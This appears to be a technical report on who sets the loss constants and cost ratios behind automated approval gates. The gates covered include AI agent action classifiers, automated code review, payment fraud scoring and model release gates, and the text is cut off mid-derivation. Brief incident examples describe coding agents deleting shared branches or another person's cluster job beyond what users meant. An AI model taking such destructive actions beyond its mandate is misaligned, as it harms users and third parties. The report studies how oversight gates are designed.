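# Who sets the loss constants in automated AI approval, and whose values they encode

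## Automated approval and the two errors it can make

An approval gate is an automated rule that allows or blocks an action, such as running an AI agent's command, changing a company's code, making a card payment, or releasing a new version of a machine-learning model. People used to make many of these decisions one at a time. Software now makes them, often without anyone reviewing the individual case.

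Volume explains much of the shift to automated approval. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the rise. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Fatigue matters too, because people who have to click "approve" all day stop reading. Users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, but a rate that high suggests that many users click by reflex.

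An approval gate can approve something it should have blocked, or block something it should have approved. Making the gate stricter or looser mostly trades one error for the other. Deciding how much of one error to accept to reduce the other is a value judgement, and every gate reflects such a choice, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

### Four kinds of gate

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the built-in default for terminal sessions. The classifier reviews shell commands and web requests, but not file edits inside the project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines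 of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Auto mode should block that command. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a similar check for actions that leave its sandbox, the restricted area where it may act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to a reviewing agent, which refused 7.

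A code change normally has to pass review before it joins the shared codebase. Meta's system, RADAR, gives each change a risk score, has a language model read it, and then either merges it without a human or sends it to one. When Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Its main setting is a percentile cutoff for risk. At the 5th percentile, the default for changes that people write, only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify. At the 50th, which Meta allows for some trusted automated sources, half qualify. GitHub, a code-hosting site, announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that an AI reviewer can now give an approval that counts toward the number a project requires. The feature is off until an administrator turns it on.

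Payment gates use a fraud score. Stripe, a payments company, scores payments from 0 to 99. Under the defaults in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more, which it considers high risk, and allows those that score 65 to 74, which it considers elevated risk. Some merchants can instead choose among the presets in Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, which range from "Maximize protection" to "Maximize revenue" and determine the blocking thresholds. A lender's automatic credit decision works the same way, but uses the chance of default instead of the chance of fraud.

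The last kind of gate stands between a newly trained model and its users. *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a tool in Google's TensorFlow toolkit that compares the new model with a baseline, such as the model in service, and marks it as "blessed" if it meets the developer's criteria. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, built a stricter version for a marketing assistant. A new build goes forward only if it meets all five thresholds, including 80% on task success and 95% on safety tests. The gate rejects the build if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, and anything in between waits for an engineer. Maiorano describes each threshold as a deliberate trade-off between deployment speed and quality.

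Several of these gates have a middle outcome in which a person decides. The payment rule in *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) approves below one threshold, declines above another, and sends everything between them to review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) treats the approval gate as a standard pattern for agents, with rules that always block, rules that always allow, and a human for the remainder. A review band makes the choice less stark, but somebody still has to set the threshold at each edge. If the band is wide enough, the reviewers go back to approving by reflex.

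### The errors and their prices

A false approval (FA) happens when the gate allows an action it should have stopped, such as the agent deleting the shared branches or a payment with the stolen card. A false rejection (FR) happens when the gate stops an action it should have allowed, such as an honest customer's payment.

The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous here because their meaning depends on what the gate's builders call a positive. Anthropic treats danger as the positive, so its "false negatives" are false approvals. When the builders of a release gate treat a good model as the positive, false approvals are "false positives" instead.

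Whether an action "should have" been rejected can be judged by the true probabilities or by the outcome. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), a paper on models that predict the outcomes of actions, counts a "false allow" when the model executes an action that an oracle with the true probabilities would have rejected. On that definition, a sensible approval that turns out badly is not an error. The derivation below classifies approvals by outcome instead, so an approval that leads to harm is a false approval even if the odds were good.

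*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) illustrates the tradeoff between the two errors with a release gate for 500 saved versions of a model, of which 10 are good enough to release. Each version takes 12 moderately correlated tests. A flawed version passes any given test 30% of the time, and a good one fails it 5% of the time. These figures are assumed, not measured from a real pipeline. If the gate requires all 12 passes, it releases 0.4 flawed versions on average and keeps 6.2 of the 10 good ones. If it requires 11, it releases 2.3 flawed versions and keeps 8.6 good ones. The looser rule therefore saves about 2.4 more good models but releases about 1.9 more bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to release a bad model than to lose a good one, which can't be determined from the test results. Pollanen points out that requiring every test to pass, though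 it sounds cautious, guards only against releasing bad models.

The loss constants supply what is missing. $C_{FA}$ is a number for how bad a false approval is, and $C_{FR}$ is a number for how bad a false rejection is. They can be in money, in hours of lost work, or in no particular unit, because for the decision only their ratio matters:

$$R = \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FR}}$$

This cost ratio, $R$, is the number of false rejections that someone judges to be as bad as one false approval.

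The designers of a gate sometimes write the constants down. *SecureBank* (2025) describes a fraud detector for banks that assigns a loss of 50 to a missed fraud and 1 to a false alarm. It presents these values as an experimental assumption, not as an estimate of what fraud costs banks in general. On the data used to set the threshold, the best setting gave 34 false alarms and 13 missed frauds, for a total loss of 34 × 1 + 13 × 50 = 684, of which missed frauds made up 650. If the designers had used 5 instead of 50, the same errors would have given a total of 99, and a different threshold might well have had the lowest loss.

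### From the cost ratio to the threshold

Once the constants are fixed, a short calculation gives the best threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the action, if approved, causes the harm the gate exists to prevent. Assume that correct decisions incur no loss.

If the gate approves, the harm occurs with probability $p$. The loss is $C_{FA}$ if the harm occurs and zero if it doesn't, so the average loss from approving is $p \times C_{FA}$.

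If the gate rejects, the rejection is correct with probability $p$. With probability $1-p$, the gate has stopped something harmless, which incurs a loss of $C_{FR}$. The average loss from rejecting is therefore $(1-p) \times C_{FR}$.

The standard rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for classifiers in general, is to take the option with the lower expected cost. So the gate should approve when

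$$p \, C_{FA} \le (1-p) \, C_{FR}$$

Moving the terms in $p$ to the left gives $p \, (C_{FA} + C_{FR}) \le C_{FR}$, and dividing by the sum of the two constants gives

$$p \le \frac{C_{FR}}{C_{FA} + C_{FR}} = \frac{1}{1+R}$$

The last step divides the numerator and denominator by $C_{FR}$. The right-hand side is the approval threshold, the highest probability of harm at which the gate should still approve.

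The same threshold is used outside work on AI agents. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses it to decide whether a factory process is reliable enough. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual allocation sequence. In the kidney case, one kind of misrouting has a loss of 1 and the opposite kind has a loss of β, which gives a threshold of 1/(1+β).

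At $R = 1$ the two errors are equally bad and the threshold is 50%, so the gate approves anything more likely safe than not. At $R = 10$ the threshold drops to 1/11, or 9.1%, and at $R = 100$ to 1/101, or 1.0%.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a set of old branches, and there is a 5% chance that one of them holds work that exists nowhere else. The table gives the average loss from each choice, counting one false rejection as 1.

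| Cost ratio $R$ | Approval threshold | Cost of approving at $p$ = 5% | Cost of rejecting at $p$ = 5% | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.95 | Approve |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.50 | 0.95 | Approve |
| 100 | 1.0% | 5.00 | 0.95 | Reject |

The command, the branches and the 5% estimate are the same in every row. The decision flips at $R = 19$, where the threshold is exactly 5%. Two engineers who agree on every fact about this deletion can still disagree about whether it should run, if one thinks losing the work is 10 times as bad as a needless interruption and the other thinks it is 100 times as bad. Better evidence might change the estimate, which could settle the matter in practice, but as long as the estimate stands, their disagreement is about the constants.

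The thresholds are lower than many people would guess. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example in which an event has a 30% chance of happening, a false alarm has a loss of 20 and a miss has a loss of 80. The expected loss is 0.70 × 20 = 14 for acting on the warning and 0.30 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so acting is better even though the event probably won't happen. If acting means blocking, this is a gate with $R = 4$ and a threshold of 20%. The same training exercise has the model check that it has both losses before it compares the options. That seems right, because a 30% probability alone doesn't justify either blocking or approving.

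The cost ratio also determines which errors in estimating $p$ matter. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* notes that an error, whatever its size, changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. Suppose the gate estimates the risk at 5% when it is really 8%. With $R = 10$, the gate approves either way. With $R = 15$, the threshold is 6.25%, and the same error lets through an action that the gate should have blocked.

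Raising $R$ reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) plots both error rates against the cost ratio for factory processes, and false rejections rise most steeply for processes close to the threshold. Almost any constants lead to the same decision in clear cases, so the choice of constants matters mainly in borderline ones.

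Real gates complicate the formula. *FraudFox* (2026), a system for screening orders, accounts for the order's price and the cost of a human investigation, so the highest fraud probability it should accept varies from order to order and the single cut-off becomes a curve. Meta's percentiles rank changes by risk without giving the probability that any one of them causes harm, so nobody can calculate a cost ratio from the setting alone.

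### Whose losses, and whose choice

Each loss constant is the sum of the losses an error causes to particular people, so someone has to decide which people to include.

Another of Anthropic's incidents shows how the choice of whose losses to count can change the decision. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computing task on a shared cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job might have belonged to someone else. In an example with invented numbers, an unnecessary block causes the user a loss of 1. Deleting the wrong job causes the user a loss of 4, in embarrassment and apologies, and causes its owner, a researcher at another institution, a loss of 36. If the constants include only the user's losses, $R$ is 4 and the threshold is 20%. If they include the owner's losses too, $R$ is 40 and the threshold is 2.4%. If the chance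 of deleting the wrong job is 5%, a gate with the 20% threshold approves the deletion and a gate with the 2.4% threshold blocks it.

The owner in this story is a third party who bears a loss from the gate's errors but neither runs the gate nor contracts for it. Including the owner's loss of 36 in the sum gives the owner standing.

The user, the user's employer, the company that sells the agent, or a regulator could set the 4 and the 36. Who sets these numbers is a separate question from whose losses they count. A vendor might count strangers' losses in full without ever asking them, and a user with complete control over the settings might leave everyone else out. Even people who agree on whose losses to count can put different numbers on them, so their agreement doesn't settle who gets to choose the numbers.

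Payments show that who sets the loss constants is a separate question from whose values they encode. The merchant picks the preset, and Stripe holds the merchant "ultimately responsible" for the payments it accepts. When a merchant changes the preset, Stripe displays estimates of the fraud that the new setting would block and the payments that the business would accept. Both figures describe the merchant's business. They count an honest customer whose card fails at the checkout only as a lost sale and leave out any other harm to that customer. A regulator could choose the preset using the same two figures, or the merchant could keep the choice and add the customer's trouble to $C_{FR}$.

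## What cost-sensitive learning does with costs, and what it takes for granted

Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with errors of unequal cost. Its methods use loss constants to make decisions, but someone else usually has to supply the constants. Some of the field's standard performance measures also contain their own assumptions about costs.

### The cost matrix

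The threshold 1/(1+R) came from a calculation in which correct decisions cost nothing, but in practice they often cost or earn something. Stopping a real fraud takes an investigator's time, and approving an honest payment earns a fee. Elkan therefore starts from a cost matrix, which assigns a cost to every combination of decision and outcome and counts benefits as negative costs. The matrix for an approval gate has four cells.

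| | Action would cause harm | Action would be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | $L_{AH}$ | $L_{AS}$ |
| Reject | $L_{RH}$ | $L_{RS}$ |

Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions require a wrong decision about an action to cost more than the right one, so $L_{AH} > L_{RH}$ and $L_{RS} > L_{AS}$. If rejecting a safe action cost no more than approving it, the gate could reject everything without adding to the loss, and a classifier would be unnecessary.

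The gate should approve when approving has the lower expected cost:

$$p\,L_{AH} + (1-p)\,L_{AS} \le p\,L_{RH} + (1-p)\,L_{RS}$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ on one side and those in $1-p$ on the other gives

$$p\,(L_{AH} - L_{RH}) \le (1-p)\,(L_{RS} - L_{AS})$$

The difference on the left is $C_{FA}$, the extra cost of approving a harmful action instead of rejecting it. The difference on the right is $C_{FR}$. The threshold is still 1/(1+R), so the four cells affect the decision only through the ratio R.

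Multiplying all four cells by the same positive number, as in switching from dollars to cents, doesn't change the decision, because the expected costs of approving and rejecting scale together. Ling and Sheng (2008) show in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding the same amount to both cells in a column doesn't change it either. If every attempted fraud leads to a $30 investigation whether or not the payment clears, the $30 cancels when the two costs are compared. A $30 charge on every rejection could change the decision, because it is added to only one row.

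All the cells in a cost matrix need a common baseline, and it is easy to get this wrong. Elkan's example is the cost matrix that comes with a widely used German credit dataset. Denying a loan costs 0 if the applicant would have defaulted and 1 if the applicant would have repaid. Approving a loan costs 5 if the applicant defaults and 0 if the applicant repays. Elkan objects that a bank that denies a loan has the same cash either way, so the two "deny" cells must be equal. The 1 is forgone profit, which the matrix counts as a loss.

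If costs are measured from the bank's position before the decision, denying an applicant costs 0 in both columns, approving a defaulter costs 5, and approving a good customer costs −1. This is the published matrix with 1 subtracted from both cells in the "repaid" column, so it leads to the same decisions, with a threshold of one in six. The difference in total cost between two gates tested on the same applicants is also the same under both matrices. But the published matrix gives wrong comparisons when the mix of applicants changes, for example from one month to the next. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer in each of the four cells with a bank that has four customers who borrow and repay. The banks' results should differ by 8, but the published matrix makes the difference 6.

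A worse mistake is to count the profit twice, as a cost of 1 when the bank rejects a good customer and a gain of 1 when it approves one. This doubles $C_{FR}$, which cuts $R$ from 5 to 2.5 and raises the threshold from 17% to 29%. Elkan recommends stating every outcome as a benefit, measured from the decision-maker's position just before the decision, because people make fewer of these mistakes that way.

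### Putting the costs to work

The simplest technique is to train the model as usual, have it estimate $p$, and use the costs only to set the threshold. Elkan recommends this for the standard learning methods he examines.

The main alternative is to build the costs into the training data. Suppose a team has 10,000 safe examples and 100 harmful ones, and $R$ is 50. It can keep all the harmful examples and only 1 in 50 of the safe ones, which leaves 200 safe examples, or it can keep everything and give each harmful example 50 times the weight. A model trained this way can use the ordinary 50% cutoff. *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning* (Petrides and Verbeke, 2020) classifies methods by whether the costs enter before, during or after training, and points out that anyone who puts costs in before training has to retrain the model when the costs change. Anyone who inspects the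 gate later could also be misled, because a 50% cutoff looks like $R = 1$ when the ratio of 50 was applied in the training data.

Ling and Sheng add that base rates and costs are interchangeable here, so doubling the share of harmful examples has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. So a team that balances its data only to help the model learn also changes the cost ratio, unless it corrects the probabilities afterwards.

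Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's payment-card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $100 payment, $C_{FA}$ is 120 and $C_{FR}$ is 22, so the threshold for refusal is a 15.5% chance of fraud. For a $1,000 payment, they are 1,020 and 40, and the threshold is 3.8%. A payment with a 10% chance of fraud should therefore be approved at $100 but refused at $1,000, even though it is probably legitimate.

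Turney (2000), in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, lists further ways in which the cost of an error can vary. It can depend on timing, since an alarm is useless once it is too late to respond, and on other decisions, since a second alarm about the same problem adds little. His taxonomy also includes the costs of running tests, asking a "teacher" for the right answer, intervening in a process, the unwanted results of intervening, computing time, collecting examples, and the human work of preparing data and interpreting the model. He observed that most of the machine-learning literature ignored all of these costs, including the cost of errors.

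A threshold only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the actions scored at 2% turn out to be harmful. A badly overconfident model can still put most cases on the correct side of a 50% cutoff, but a 2% cutoff requires it to distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk.

*Improving a Credit Scoring Model by Incorporating Bank Statement Derived Features* (Bunker, Naeem and Zhang, 2016) gives enough detail to show how much this can matter. The researchers built a model for a New Zealand lender from data on 7,401 good applicants and 121 bad ones, and ran it at six cost ratios. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, compare the model with approving everyone. Each wrongly rejected good applicant counts as 1.

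| Cost ratio entered | Good applicants rejected | Bad applicants approved | Total cost of the model's decisions | Total cost of approving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342 | 71 | 413 | 121 |
| 2 | 470 | 63 | 596 | 242 |
| 5 | 701 | 54 | 971 | 605 |
| 10 | 908 | 48 | 1,388 | 1,210 |
| 20 | 1,162 | 41 | 1,982 | 2,420 |
| 50 | 1,525 | 38 | 3,425 | 6,050 |

At every ratio up to 10, the lender would have done better without the model. With calibrated probabilities and the right threshold, that should happen only by chance. The likely cause is the learning method, naive Bayes, which Elkan describes as good at ranking cases but prone to producing probabilities that are too extreme. Even a lender whose true ratio was 50 would have done slightly better by entering 20, for a total of 3,212, though that comparison depends on three bad loans.

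Several methods can correct the probabilities. Isotonic regression, for instance, sorts past cases by score and averages the outcomes of neighbouring cases until the estimated risk never falls as the score rises. Another option is to skip the probabilities and search past data for the cutoff with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng note that this requires only a good ranking. With either approach, someone has to supply the costs before a cutoff can be chosen.

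### Adding a human reviewer

In an approval gate, the person who reviews uncertain cases corresponds to Turney's "teacher". Turney adds a row to the cost matrix for asking the teacher, and argues that a learner should compare the expected cost of deciding alone with the cost of asking.

Let a review cost $c$, and suppose at first that the reviewer is always right. Approving has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FA}$, so it beats review when

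$$p < \frac{c}{C_{FA}}$$

Rejecting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FR}$, so it beats review when

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{C_{FR}}$$

Between the two thresholds, the gate should send the case to the reviewer. With $C_{FA} = 1000$, $C_{FR} = 20$ and $c = 5$, it approves below 5/1000, or 0.5%, and rejects above 1 − 5/20, or 75%. Without a reviewer, the same constants give a single threshold of 2.0%.

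The ratio $R$ is no longer enough to determine the gate's behaviour. Constants of 100 and 2 also give $R = 50$, but a review that costs 5 is not worth having when rejecting the action costs at most 2. With constants of 1000 and 20, review is worth having as long as it costs less than 19.6, the expected cost of either approving or rejecting at the single threshold.

Reviewers make mistakes, and these matter more than one might expect. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds the expected cost of the reviewer's errors to the cost of the review. The last column below includes both costs for a reviewer who gets 10% of cases wrong.

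| Probability of harm | Approve | Reject | Review, no mistakes | Review, 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 20.0 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 1% | 10 | 19.8 | 5 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 100 | 18.0 | 5 | 16.8 |
| 50% | 500 | 10.0 | 5 | 56.0 |
| 80% | 800 | 4.0 | 5 | 85.4 |

With the fallible reviewer, the review band shrinks from 0.5%–75% to about 0.8%–11%. When the chance of harm is 50%, stopping the action is better than sending it to a person, because review still leaves a 5% chance of losing 1,000. If the reviewer approves everything by reflex, review costs $c$ more than automatic approval and prevents no harm.

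### Where the costs come from

Ling and Sheng state the field's usual assumption that the cost matrix is "given and known". They say that domain experts can provide it, or that it can be "learned via other approaches", and move on to the algorithms. *Proper Losses for Learning with Example-Dependent Costs* (Hepburn, McConville and colleagues, 2018) makes the same assumption, with every example having its own matrix in both training and testing. An early exception is a paper by Zadrozny and Elkan, which Elkan recommended to other researchers in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001). Their paper treats the costs of new cases as unknown and estimates them. These estimates help predict the size of a loss, such as how much money a case involves, but they don't show how to weigh that loss against a different kind of harm.

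For teams that don't have costs, Ling and Sheng relay a substitute rule that makes the costs inversely proportional to how common each class is. If there are 580 honest payments for every fraud, a missed fraud counts as much as 580 false alarms. The rule is convenient, but the rarity of a class doesn't determine how serious it is to misclassify it. The German credit data has 2.3 good borrowers for every bad one, so the rule would give an $R$ of 2.3, while $R$ is 5 in the matrix published with the data.

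Some researchers borrow their ratio from earlier papers. Elshaar and Sadaoui (2020), in *Cost-sensitive Semi-supervised Classification for Fraud Applications*, built a detector for shill bidding, in which an auction seller uses other accounts to push up the price. They write that they cannot estimate the monetary cost of an error. They set the penalty for a false alarm at 1 and tried penalties from 2 to 5 for a missed fraud, partly because those values were the most common in previous research, though they note that the earlier papers gave no reasons for them. They also chose this range because a higher penalty might lead the model to accuse too many honest bidders, which is a judgement about how much harm to those bidders matters.

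Bunker and colleagues didn't estimate costs either. They tabulated ratios from 1 to 50 and left the exact figure for further work with the lender. This is more candid than picking one number and shows the lender the effect of each ratio, but it doesn't settle which ratio to use.

Costs taken from a firm's accounts have a firmer basis. In *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees*, Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten (2015) set the cost of a missed card fraud at the amount of the transaction and the cost of a false alert at the expense of investigating it. For loans, a false approval costs the share of the credit line that the lender expects to lose in a default. A false rejection costs the lost profit, less what the lender expects to make by lending the money to someone else. These figures vary sensibly from case to case, and a lender could check them. But they count only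 the firm's losses and leave out any harm to the applicant. If another borrower is just as profitable, turning away a good applicant costs the lender almost nothing.

More recent work mostly follows the same pattern. The ratio of 50 in *SecureBank* (2025) was also an assumption. Singh and colleagues set a missed positive at 10 and a false alarm at 1 across 15 datasets on subjects as different as card fraud, oil spills, breast lesions and diseased trees. One of the 15 is the German credit data, whose own matrix uses 5. Another is used to predict which people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000, and it's hard to say what decision the 10 would refer to there. Singh and colleagues vary the 10 between 5 and 50 in a sensitivity analysis, which shows how far the results depend on it but gives no reason to prefer one value.

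The model in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) comes closest to the gates in this report. It answers a system's request to act with yes, no or "TBD". The paper "does not estimate application-specific costs" but reports the errors at different thresholds so that users can apply their own cost matrix.

A good argument for this division of labour is that a researcher can't know what a missed fraud costs every bank, and a number built into the model would be harder to change than one in a settings file. But it depends on somebody downstream having a cost matrix, and none of these papers shows a user producing one. The papers are only a handful of examples, too few to show how common each practice is, but they span 2001 to 2026, which suggests that the gap isn't just a sign of a young field.

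### Costs hidden in performance measures

A team that never writes down a cost ratio still adopts one when it chooses a measure for comparing models. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, counts every error the same, which amounts to setting $R = 1$. In the New Zealand data, approving everyone is 98.4% accurate, even though it means approving all 121 bad applicants.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify the measures reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, and FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, the most common measure was AUC.

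In 2009, the statistician David Hand argued that AUC, the area under the ROC curve, contains a hidden assumption about costs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so calculating it requires neither a threshold nor a cost. But if the scores are calibrated and the user always picks the best threshold for the costs at hand, AUC is equivalent to an average loss over many cost ratios, with each ratio weighted by how often the model produces the corresponding score.

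Suppose one model gives most actions a score near 5% and another gives most actions a score near 50%. AUC measures the first mainly at cost ratios around 19 and the second mainly at cost ratios around 1. Comparing their AUCs therefore means assuming a different severity of false approval for each model, even though nobody chose either assumption. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) likens this to "letting the choice of measuring instrument depend on the object being measured".

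Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages the loss over the same distribution of costs for every model. He suggested reporting it twice, once with a distribution reflecting the researcher's own beliefs about the errors and once with a standard one, Beta(2,2), so that studies can be compared. The 2012 paper proposes a lopsided standard distribution for problems in which one class is rare, and notes that no distribution can be fully objective for every problem. Beta(2,2) puts the most weight on equal costs and only about 0.1% on ratios of 49 or more. A gate that blocks anything above a 2% risk implies a ratio of 49, so a team using one would learn very little from an H-measure computed with Beta(2,2).

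Defenders of AUC have replied in two ways. One reply, in *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011), is that the expected loss depends on how people set thresholds as well as on the costs. Hand assumes that they choose the best threshold for a known cost. If they instead choose what share of cases to flag, and that share could be anything from none to all, the expected loss is a simple function of AUC and doesn't depend on the model's scores. Some gates do flag a chosen share, such as those that use Meta's percentile cutoffs for code changes. The reply shows that AUC can be coherent, but it relies on an average over every possible share, so AUC still isn't a good guide to a gate fixed at the 5th percentile.

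The other reply is that Hand's own distribution is a guess. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls his assumptions arbitrary and notes that AUC's supporters find them unnatural. The criticism is fair, and the 2012 paper partly concedes it. Still, people can see and dispute an explicit guess more easily than weights that come from the model's scores.

*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how models with the same accuracy and AUC can differ. Two models score two positive cases, which for a gate would be harmful actions, at 60% and 90%. Model A scores two safe actions at 20% and 70%, and model B scores them at 10% and 80%. Both models have an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.75. The paper calls B strictly more dangerous because its mistake is more confident. For a gate, which model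 is worse depends on the cost ratio. At $R = 5$ the threshold is 16.7%, so both models block both harmful actions, but A also blocks both safe actions while B blocks only one. B does worse only when $R$ is between about 0.25 and 0.43, where a false rejection is more than twice as bad as a false approval.

### Decision curves and a range of ratios

Medical statisticians have a method that keeps the cost ratio in view. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots a model's "net benefit" at each threshold. For a gate that handles $n$ actions, the net benefit is

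$$\frac{\text{harmful actions stopped}}{n} - \frac{1}{R} \times \frac{\text{safe actions stopped}}{n}$$

The second term converts false rejections into the same units as the harm prevented. Approving everything scores zero, so a model that scores below zero is worse than having no gate.

Bunker and colleagues' counts are enough to sketch a curve for the New Zealand lender. At a ratio of 50, the model stops 83 bad loans and rejects 1,525 good applicants, for a net benefit of 83 − 1,525/50, or 52.5 bad loans avoided. At a ratio of 20 the net benefit is 21.9, and at 10 it is −17.8. To decide whether to use the model, the lender would only need to know whether its ratio was safely above the point where the curve crosses zero, somewhere between 10 and 20.

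A team that wants a single score for choosing between models, rather than a curve, can use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. It is also an average loss over every possible threshold, with equal weight on each. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that much of this weight falls on trade-offs no doctor would accept. For an approval gate, half the weight goes to thresholds above 50%, where false rejections count as worse than false approvals.

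Flores and colleagues agree with the criticism and propose a repair. Their position is consequentialist, in that they want to judge a classifier by the results of the decisions people make with it. They ask practitioners for the lowest and highest thresholds that would be reasonable, $a$ and $b$, and average the loss only between them. The calculation moves every prediction $s$ below $a$ up to $a$ and every prediction above $b$ down to $b$, since no threshold in the range would treat the original and the moved prediction differently. With outcomes $y$ of 0 or 1, and $[\,\cdot\,]$ for the moved value, the score is

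$$\frac{1}{b-a}\Big(\text{mean of } (y-[s])^2 \;-\; \text{mean of } (y-[y])^2\Big)$$

The second mean subtracts the error that even perfect predictions would show after the same adjustment. A lower score is better. Flores and colleagues argue that two endpoints are easier to obtain and defend than the full distribution the H-measure requires.

Flores and colleagues tested the idea on tamoxifen, a drug that doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. An older standard recommends it above a 1.66% risk, the US Preventive Services Task Force says 3%, and other sources use 2%. These thresholds imply an $R$ between 32 and 59, meaning that a missed case is 32 to 59 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription. The study compared four models, one of which was tuned to a 2% threshold. The tuned model had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the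 others. But when the loss was averaged over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the tuned model was the best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. It remained the best after moderate changes to the endpoints of that range.

The same models, tested on the same patients, thus swap ranks when the range of acceptable trade-offs changes. This supports the claim that evaluation needs input on costs, though it is one case study with a model tuned for the range in question. The method also needs calibrated probabilities, and it weights every threshold in the range equally, which is another, milder choice about costs. The endpoints depend on judgement too. The tamoxifen range exists because medical authorities disagree, and different authorities would have produced a different range.

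Asking for a range still makes the task easier. If the same model performs best across the whole range, people who think $R$ is 32 and people who think it is 59 can agree on which model to use. But they can't both have their preferred threshold, since a patient with a 2% risk gets the drug under one threshold but not the other. The same problem arises for every case inside the range when a gate has to approve or reject.

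## Cost ratios that nobody wrote down

A gate's implied cost ratio is the value of $R$, or the range of values, for which its settings would be the best choice. This ratio may not match the beliefs of the people who chose the settings. An engineer who leaves a cutoff at 50% may well think that a false approval is a hundred times as bad as a false rejection, and may never have noticed that the cutoff implies a cost ratio.

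### Recovering the ratio from a threshold

If a gate applies a threshold $t$ to a calibrated probability of harm, the formula for the best threshold can run backwards. Since $t = 1/(1+R)$,

$$R = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

A 10% threshold, for example, implies a ratio of 9. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) contains an early version of this step. Its method finds a weight for each class with no costs as input, then uses Elkan's formula to calculate the "equivalent" misclassification cost, the one that would have produced the same threshold.

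How easily anyone can recover the ratio depends on what the gate's builders wrote down. An explicit constant, such as the 50 in *SecureBank*, needs no recovery. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google tool that takes a cost ratio from the user and finds the best cutoff for it on the loaded data. If the user enters nothing, the ratio defaults to 1.0 and the tool looks for the cutoff with the highest accuracy. Before any such search, the cutoff defaults to 0.5. The two defaults agree if the probabilities are calibrated, but otherwise a cutoff of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any particular ratio.

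The default of 1.0 is a placeholder, and Wexler and colleagues don't present it as the right answer. They give the example of cancer screening, where a false alarm may be preferable to a missed cancer. If nobody replaces the default, it becomes the gate's cost ratio.

A target fixes a result, such as 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the models a gate releases are good, while a rule fixes a procedure, such as "every test must pass". Neither includes costs. Finding the cost ratio that either implies also requires knowing how often the tests err and how common harmful cases are.

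### Recovering the ratio from error rates

Some gates output only yes or no, so they have no threshold to read. Their error rates can still indicate something about $R$ if there is another setting to compare them with.

Let $q$ be the share of actions that are harmful, $m$ the share of harmful actions that the gate misses, and $f$ the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Counting one false rejection as 1, the average loss per action is

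$$q\,m\,R + (1-q)\,f$$

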